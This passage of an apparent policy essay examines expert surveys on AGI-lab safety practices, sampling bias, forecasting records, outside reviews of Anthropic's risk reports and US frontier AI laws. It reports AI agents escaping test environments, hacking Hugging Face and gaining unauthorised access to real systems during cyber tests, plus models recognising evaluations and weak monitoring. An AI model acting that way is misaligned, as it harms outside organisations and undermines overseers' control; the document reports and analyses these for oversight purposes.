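3. Should the law require this audit and fine companies that release a model without it?
4. What is the longest delay at which you would still support the legal requirement?
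5. If a regulator could enforce only one measure, should it choose this audit, mandatory incident reports or stronger protection for whistleblowers?
6. What is your main reason, and what evidence would change your mind?
7. How many audits of this kind have you taken part in, and what did they find?

The first question asks for an estimate that someone could later compare with the results of real audits. The second and third separate prudence, moral duty and law. The question about delay shows how much respondents would give up for the audit, and the forced choice shows whether they prefer it to the alternatives. Uuk and colleagues similarly forced a choice by limiting each respondent to ten measures. The last two questions let readers judge the reasoning and experience behind an answer, which a score does not show.

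A survey might find that 95% of respondents thought the company would be unwise to skip the audit, 70% thought it would be acting wrongly, and 55% wanted the law to require it. Support for the law might fall to 30% if the delay reached three months. A legislature could learn much more from these results than from the original 98%, because it would know that a legal requirement for a quick audit had majority support among these experts and a requirement for a slow one did not.

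To measure the effect of wording directly, researchers could randomly give half the respondents the old statement and the other half an equally specific new one. Any large difference in answers would then be hard to attribute to who was in each group. If answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9, as they did for the more disputed statements in the thresholds survey, a test with 166 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.4 points. With 51 people, the difference would have to be about 0.7 points for the same chance of detection.

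Detailed questions have drawbacks. Respondents might reject the assumption that an audit takes four weeks, or their answers might become useless when auditors develop faster methods. Respondents would also need several minutes for each practice, so one survey could not cover 50. A short abstract questionnaire could first identify the practices worth pursuing, and a detailed one could then cover the four or five that a legislature is seriously considering.

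## Do the answers depend on who is asked?

Better questions would show what respondents meant, but a different group of experts might still answer differently. A legislator who cites the 98% support for outside audits is treating the views of 51 people as the opinion of a field. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered less for audits than a critic might expect, but it may matter a good deal for rules that require companies to report to a public authority.

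### Who received an invitation

Schuett and colleagues drew up their 2023 list by choosing sectors, then organisations in each sector, then people in each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from outside those organisations. They considered people's availability and willingness to take part as well as their expertise. No respondent gave government as their sector.

Every step relied on the researchers' judgement, and they admit the list probably favoured experts they already knew. One named respondent, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. Of the 12 named respondents from AGI labs, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The other lab respondents stayed anonymous. Some may have worked at OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether "lab staff" means the staff of several companies or mainly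 of one.

The list also leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. The researchers suggest that later surveys add people from fields such as human-computer interaction and organisation studies, along with junior and less well-known experts.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) set a much looser condition, accepting any researcher who regarded their own work as relevant to AI safety or ethics. They surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through a conference. Respondents rated how useful various research methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of human skills and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods with human participants 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. This preference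 was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers.

Technical and sociotechnical experts might agree that companies should commission audits but disagree about what auditors should do. Technical experts might ask for automated tests, and sociotechnical experts for trials with real users. The choice of experts could therefore change what an audit rule requires, even if the percentage who support audits stayed the same.

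### The experts who did not reply

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 41 did not take part. Nobody knows what those 41 think, but simple arithmetic limits how much their answers could have changed the result. If *N* people receive an invitation, *n* reply and *a* agree, the share of all those invited who agree must satisfy

$$\frac{a}{N} \le \text{share} \le \frac{a + (N - n)}{N}$$

For audits, *a* is 50, so the true share lies between 54% and 99%. The lower figure assumes that every non-respondent would have disagreed.

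It is very unlikely that all 41 people who didn't respond oppose audits. Only one of the 51 respondents did, so people's opinions about audits would have to predict almost perfectly whether they answer an email. People also ignore surveys because they are busy or never see the message, and the researchers sent extra reminders partly because they worried about spam filters. If half of the 41 supported audits, overall support would be about 77%.

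Some people may have declined because of their opinions, though. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a misleading label, or that no company should try to build it, might not want to rate advice on how to build it responsibly. The survey may therefore have missed people who oppose audits as pointless or too weak, or people who would support a much stricter rule.

The survey is still useful to legislators even if none of the people who didn't respond would support audits, because a majority of the 92 people invited did. A majority of those invited supported 16 of the 50 practices, including red teaming, incident reporting and pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Notifying a state actor before deployment did not reach that threshold. It was supported by 37 respondents, so support among all 92 could be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

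In either of the later surveys, even a unanimous answer could reflect the views of only a minority of the experts invited. In the thresholds survey, 44% of those invited took part, and Uuk and colleagues analysed answers from 25% of those they invited.

The calculation also covers only the 92 people invited. If 400 people had the relevant expertise in 2023, the 50 known supporters of audits were 12.5% of them, and the survey sets no firm limit on how many of the 308 uninvited experts agreed. One can still argue that the uninvited experts probably held similar views, but this depends on how the researchers chose the 92.

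### Whether laboratory staff lower the bar

AI lab staff agreed with the 2023 statements more strongly than other groups did, which suggests that they don't endorse only what their employers can easily do, an obvious worry about surveying them. Their mean agreement across the statements was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues report that both differences from lab staff are statistically significant, and infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

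This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated each rating as though it came from a different person. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The count, *U*, can't exceed the number of pairs. With 25 lab employees and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, but the reported *U* is 325,295. A number that large is possible only if the researchers pooled the ratings, up to 1,250 from lab staff and 650 from academics.

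One person's 50 ratings are not 50 independent opinions, since someone who likes one safety practice tends to like others. If each person gives *m* ratings and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* ratings are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,250 ratings from lab staff would be worth about 116. The test therefore overstates how sure anyone can be that the groups differ. The reported *U* for lab staff and civil society is 1,106,715, which is too large even for pooled ratings from groups of 25 and 13, so there must be an error somewhere in that comparison.

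The averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results. Averaged across all practices, the scores are about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics, and 1.3 for civil society. On the 30 compulsory statements, academics averaged 1.6 and lab staff 1.4. There are 13 academics in the paper's text but 11 in its tables, so the researchers may have grouped some people differently in the two analyses. It seems safest to conclude that lab staff were about as supportive as the others overall.

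An overall average could hide resistance to particular rules. The table shows the mean agreement with some practices that would expose a company to scrutiny or limit what it does.

| AGI labs should... | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
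| register large training runs with a state actor | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| notify a state actor before deploying powerful models | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Lab staff supported audits as strongly as anyone else. They were more willing than others to let outside researchers and even rivals examine their models, but less keen on pausing and on telling a government what they were about to do. A panel made up only of academics would have reported fairly strong support for notifying a government, while a panel of only lab staff would have reported lukewarm support.

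None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the tests could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between lab staff and academics on notifying a state actor is about 2.8 times its standard error, which would be fairly strong evidence if this had been the only question. But with 50 statements to compare, a gap of that size could appear somewhere by chance.

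The thresholds survey makes luck a less convincing explanation, because private-sector participants again gave less support to involving a public body. Schuett and colleagues list five statements on which they differed from everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| There should be separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download | -0.42 | 0.52 |
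| Companies should notify an independent public body if they exceed a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |

These groups were probably small too. Every private-sector mean is a multiple of 1/12 and every other mean is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that the comparison included only about 12 people from companies and 33 from elsewhere. The private sector also includes many companies that do not build frontier models. Still, each of the five gaps is at least three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, even with 98 statements compared. And two surveys with different participants found company employees less enthusiastic about reporting to a public authority, the kind of duty a binding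 rule would often impose.

### Why company staff might answer differently

Company staff may know more. An engineer might doubt that a government office with no technical staff could do anything useful with a notice, or might have seen a small training run produce a more dangerous model than a large one. The private-sector participants were also less worried about the limits of evaluations. They may know that the tests are better than outsiders believe, or they may be too trusting of tests their own companies wrote. Asking them to predict the results of future evaluations would help show which explanation is right.

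Self-selection could bias the scores in the opposite direction. Employees who agree to take a survey on AI governance probably care about the subject and may work on it. An engineer rushing to finish a product might have answered quite differently. The survey would then overstate support for safety rules within AI companies, and lab staff's lukewarm response to notifying the state would be more striking, because it appeared even among people likely to be sympathetic.

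Reputation is a weaker explanation. The 2023 researchers collected opinions and names in separate questionnaires, so respondents gained little public credit by supporting red teaming. They may still have wanted to think well of their employer, or to describe what it already did as good practice.

A more cynical explanation is that employees of large companies favour rules that would burden smaller competitors. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, raised similar suspicions. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that some academics and practitioners suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially backed the statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the approach, although Meta's chief scientist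 signed the statement.

The survey answers do not fit well with the explanation that lab staff want to handicap smaller rivals. We would expect staff with that aim to be especially supportive of expensive security and limits on open-source models. In 2023, they supported military-grade information security less than the other two groups did (1.3, against 1.5 for academics and 1.7 for civil society), and supported restrictions on open-sourcing about as much. In the thresholds survey, the private sector opposed separate thresholds for open models. A company may still lobby for things that its employees did not have in mind when they answered a survey.

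Self-interest is a simpler explanation for the reluctance to involve the state, because a company that has to notify a regulator loses some control over its release date. But this does not show that the respondents were insincere or wrong. Experts outside the companies have interests too. An academic may depend on a grant from a company, and a campaigner's job may depend on people taking AI risk seriously. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, one policy manager at a non-profit found it "very problematic" that people trust AI companies' evidence because the companies have the best scientists, when the companies also have commercial reasons to make their models look robust. Another interviewee suspected that the AI safety community was somewhat prejudiced against research from traditional universities.

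Company staff know things that nobody else does, so excluding them would be a mistake. Researchers could instead publish the results for each sector separately and ask respondents about their employers, shareholdings and funding. A legislator could then see whether a majority of every group supports a proposal. For third-party audits in 2023 it evidently did, since each group had a mean of 1.8.

### Whether staff can speak freely

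These comparisons assume that company employees say what they think. That assumption became harder to rely on in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Two of them had worked on the investigation of an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for the way he did it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

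In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs. They say Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, that senior staff knew, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

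ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a different account from OpenAI, which said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and an employee who has lost a job may not be the best judge of why.

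For surveys, the effect on colleagues matters more than who was right. Wang warned the remaining staff that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." The letter also describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. The researchers have an obvious interest in making this claim, and nobody has published a survey of how widespread this fear is.

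The dismissals cannot have influenced the 2023 answers, and an anonymous rating of a general statement reveals no secrets. More useful questionnaires, which researchers might send next, would be riskier to answer. An employee who reports what an audit found, or how the company responded, may be disclosing confidential information even without giving a name. That employee could be breaking a legitimate rule, if OpenAI's account is right, or might be fired even for careful contact with outsiders, if the researchers' account is right. Either way, some of the people with the best evidence about audits have a reason not to share it.

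If the most worried employees stopped replying, a survey would probably understate company staff's support for outside scrutiny. Those who did reply might also choose answers that were safer for them. Researchers can collect responses through an independent body and publish only totals, but this does little to protect one of only three people who worked on an audit. Legal protection might help more. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

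Many employees do speak in public. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists at OpenAI and Thinking Machines, another AI company. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The statement's one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is more modest than the call to slow down described in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

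This is good evidence that lab staff don't always resist government involvement. It is weaker evidence about whether they can contradict their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without opposing management. Surveying staff about a rule their company was lobbying against would be a harder test.

### Experts and the public

Expert surveys leave out almost everyone an AI safety rule would protect. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published one of the few direct comparisons of expert and public opinion on AI. It put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

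The two groups were much closer on regulation. When asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough". Experts can evidently be far more hopeful about AI than other people and still want similar government action. But the question did not mention audits or any other specific practice, so the answers do not show whether the public shares the experts' priorities.

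The public consultation alongside the thresholds survey came closer to the experts' subject, but its participants are better described as a second group of specialists who volunteered than as typical members of the public. The OECD announced the consultation on its website, by email and on LinkedIn. The 45 participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers, and at least three had also answered the expert survey. When they discussed how to set thresholds, 12 stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation.

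A more useful poll would present the same detailed audit proposal to frontier developers' staff, independent experts and a random sample of the public. All respondents would estimate how many dangerous models the audits would catch and say how long a delay they would accept in return.

If experts expected audits to catch half of the dangerous models and the public expected them to catch nearly all, a legislator would have good reason to prefer the experts' estimate and to warn the public against expecting too much. If the experts would accept a delay of two weeks and the public one of six months, the legislator would have much less reason to side with the experts, because defenders of public authority have a strong case that the public should decide what risk is acceptable. The public might change its mind after learning about the drawbacks of a six-month delay, such as slower medical research,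 so pollsters should explain them before asking the question.

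## Have experts been right about AI and its safeguards?

A legislator who prefers the experts' estimate of what audits would catch assumes that experts are good at such estimates. Researchers can check a related assumption, that experts are good at making predictions about AI, because the outcomes of many of their predictions are now known. There is also some experience with the safeguards that experts endorsed in 2023.

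### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

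Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

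Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the questions had been independent, the experts' figures would imply only a 0.2% chance that all four things would happen. But faster progress in AI generally would make all four more likely, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be.

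Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The AI experts' greater accuracy may be due as much to a general optimism about technology as to their knowledge of AI.

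Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, which would have placed at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This supports the view that legislators should trust experts over their own impressions. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

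The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it still did not beat extending the trend. This is a reason for legislators to survey many experts rather than rely on one expert witness.

Predictions about more distant events are less stable. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Their 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116. The two questions are similar, so a difference of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

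The Forecasting Research Institute has since assembled a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and surveys them about once a month. Researchers can therefore see how quickly the same experts respond to surprises, instead of comparing surveys of different people taken years apart.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions is not yet a guide to whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The probabilities of catastrophe in the 2026 Delphi study are also untested, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

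### Why good forecasters may misjudge safeguards

Experts can predict a test score by extending a trend, then check the prediction against the result. It is harder to check whether an audit prevented an accident, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the audit. Experts who overrate audits may therefore never discover their mistake. Judging safeguards also takes different knowledge from predicting test scores. A researcher might have predicted the Olympiad result correctly without knowing whether managers delay a release when an auditor finds a flaw.

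Mistakes about capabilities can still make a safeguard less useful than its supporters expected. A respondent who endorsed dangerous capability evaluations in 2023 may have assumed testers would have years to develop harder tests. By March 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models precisely.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have told from this result whether the model was covered. The time horizon measures general ability rather than a particular danger,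 but testers of dangerous capabilities also need harder tasks.

### When the test causes the accident

The 2023 respondents rated dangerous capability evaluations among the best practices on the list. Nobody asked them whether the evaluations might cause harm, and some evaluations did cause harm in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, which was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

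Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems.

These incidents do not show that companies should stop testing. AISI learned something about the model's behaviour that its test of hacking skill was not designed to measure, and it no longer allows internet access by default. But a law that required evaluations without requiring testers to contain the model could create a new source of accidents. If experts are asked only whether companies should run evaluations, their answers cannot show how they would weigh that danger.

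Test results also need interpretation. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a configuration error, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Results can also be harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis linked such recognition to a model's choices in 43% of one set of audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A company has an interest in the more reassuring interpretation, which is one reason to ask an outsider to examine the evidence.

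### An outside review of Anthropic's safety case

METR's review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of what an outsider can and cannot establish. That part concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued through a series of claims that the risk of catastrophe was low:

- The models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed.
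- The harm to expect from misalignment it already knew about was low.
- Severe misalignment that ran through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone undetected.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in many of the cases considered.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence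 suggested.

Good safeguards might keep working as a model improves, but a safety argument based on limited capabilities becomes weaker with every advance. The forecasting record suggests that the argument could weaken sooner than experts expect. A regulator who relied on METR's conclusion would therefore need a new assessment for each substantially more capable model.

The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report of Anthropic, which had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

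### How much an auditor's agreement proves

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion several times. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that two earlier models posed very little risk. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find all the misbehaviour.

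Agreement is informative only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed had the risk been high. Let *h* be the probability, before the review, that the risk is high. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer calls the risk low when it is actually high, and *s* the chance that the reviewer calls it low when it is low. After a reassuring review, the probability that the risk is high is

$$P = \frac{hq}{hq + (1-h)s}$$

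Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being high risk, and a reviewer would give a low-risk model a reassuring review 95% of the time. If the reviewer would miss a high risk 10% of the time, a reassuring review lowers the probability of high risk from 10% to about 1.2%. If the reviewer would miss it 60% of the time, the probability falls only to about 6.6%. Nobody knows how often reviewers miss high risks in frontier models. Testing auditors on models with deliberately hidden flaws would help estimate this rate.

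The absence of known accidents is also weak reassurance. In its March review, METR said its confidence came partly from the weeks Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without a major incident. But in January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR was referring to public use, so the discovery does not contradict its statement, but it does show that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

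Anthropic's discovery of the January incident is some of the better evidence in favour of audits. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed the set containing the January incident, which it later noticed while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four. It might have found the gap in its search without preparing for an outside review, but a survey about audits should collect concrete observations like this one.

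Outsiders can also disagree with a company about facts that a rule might depend on. Anthropic's August report discussed the danger that AI systems could automate AI research and speed up development too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law attached duties to such a threshold, whether the company had to comply could depend on how this disagreement was settled.

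### Access and secrecy

Auditors depend heavily on the company for what they can learn. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run a few tests of its own over ten business days. It received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

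Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic says evaluators need both expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but even an unpaid evaluator without shares depends on the company for access.

Assessors with better access may still be unable to give the public better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations. Readers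 therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as a legislator reading a survey has to trust the respondents.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, gives three reasons:

- Companies could learn from one another's methods.
- Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid AI development, could help to set standards.
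- Other people could judge whether the evaluators had done their work well, so companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

The last reason matters most for a legislator who wants to rely on audits. But publishing everything could help a less careful company build dangerous models sooner. A regulator could read the full evidence in confidence, which would provide some check on the evaluators, though independent scientists still couldn't examine it.

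Cotra also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor normally checks specific claims against a known standard, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would instead have outside groups investigate open questions and generate new evidence. If Cotra is right, many of the 2023 respondents endorsed a practice that could not yet exist in its strict sense. There is still a good case for their endorsement, because outside investigators have learned things worth knowing. But none of these reviews measured how many accidents audits prevent.

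### Putting expert opinion to the test

A study that measured this would show whether audits work, but it would provide little evidence about whether experts can tell which practices work. Respondents in 2023 endorsed nearly every practice, with average agreement of 85%, so they would deserve little credit for endorsing audits if audits prove effective.

Researchers could instead measure the effects of several practices, including some that experts ranked low, and check whether the higher-ranked ones worked better. With 12 practices, the correlation between the experts' ranking and the ranking by measured effect would have to be about 0.59 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This would take a lot of work because each practice would need its own study.

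Predictions would provide a quicker test if researchers recorded them before companies adopted a practice. Experts might give the probability that auditors will find a serious, previously unknown problem in at least half of the first 20 audits. Researchers could score each answer by

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If it does not happen, an expert who said 90% scores 0.81, and one who said 30% scores 0.09. Researchers should compare the experts with a simple rule, such as assuming that new audits will find problems as often as past ones did, since the tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat such rules. Over many questions, the scores would also help in weighting experts, which is the purpose of Cooke's method.

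Accident counts are hard to use because they depend on how many incidents are detected as well as how many occur. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents a year and detects 30% of them, so it reports three. Audits then reduce the true number to six but raise the detection rate to 80%, so the company reports about five. Reported incidents have risen by more than half, although real ones have fallen by 40%. A regulator who looked only at the reports would conclude that audits had made the company less safe.

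One remedy is to search records from before and after the change with the same method. Another is to have the company and the auditor search the same records separately and compare what they find. If the company finds 20 incidents, the auditor finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the auditor has found half of the incidents the company found. If it also found half of all incidents, there were about 30, and both searches missed about five. This estimate works only if the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

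Comparing companies would help separate the effect of audits from other changes. Suppose one developer's incidents fall from eight to four per million tasks after it introduces audits, while those of a similar developer without audits fall from eight to six. If both companies would otherwise have improved equally, the audits account for a reduction of about two, not four. That assumption is doubtful when audits are voluntary, because careful companies may volunteer first and would probably have improved more anyway.

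METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. If METR repeated the pilot, researchers could compare changes at companies that adopted a safety practice with changes at those that did not. With only four companies, one unusually dangerous model could hide the practice's effect, so researchers would need to count near misses as well as accidents.

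## How laws, codes and standards bodies use professional agreement

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI safety, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that make the most capable models. The laws and the code all refer to good practice in the field, but the American laws require much less of companies on this point than a quick reading suggests. It is also hard to show that expert surveys influenced any of these texts.

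### What the American laws make binding

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and the others include cybersecurity and the use of third parties to assess risks.

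A company can meet this requirement by describing its approach, without adopting any particular practice. The Act does not define "industry-consensus", so the company decides whose agreement counts and how much is enough. It could apparently write that it had considered outside model audits and rejected them.

The company's firmer obligation is to comply with its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the law lets the company choose its standards and methods, then holds it to that choice.

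This can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before each release and once stops after three, while another promises only "appropriate" testing and always stops after one. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first tested for three times as long. A company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the vaguer promise.

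Some of California's duties do not depend on the framework. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. The legislature also made its own value judgement when it defined catastrophic risk to cover certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the Act does not say how likely such an incident must be before a company has to withhold a model, and each company sets its own thresholds.

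New York came closer to answering that question. The original RAISE Act would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

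The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with California's approach. Companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" industry consensus best practices, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording but still does not require them to adopt any. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general will mostly have to compare a company's conduct with its own document, whereas the original version would have required someone to judge whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

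Illinois used the same clause in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. The Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the version the Senate passed delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

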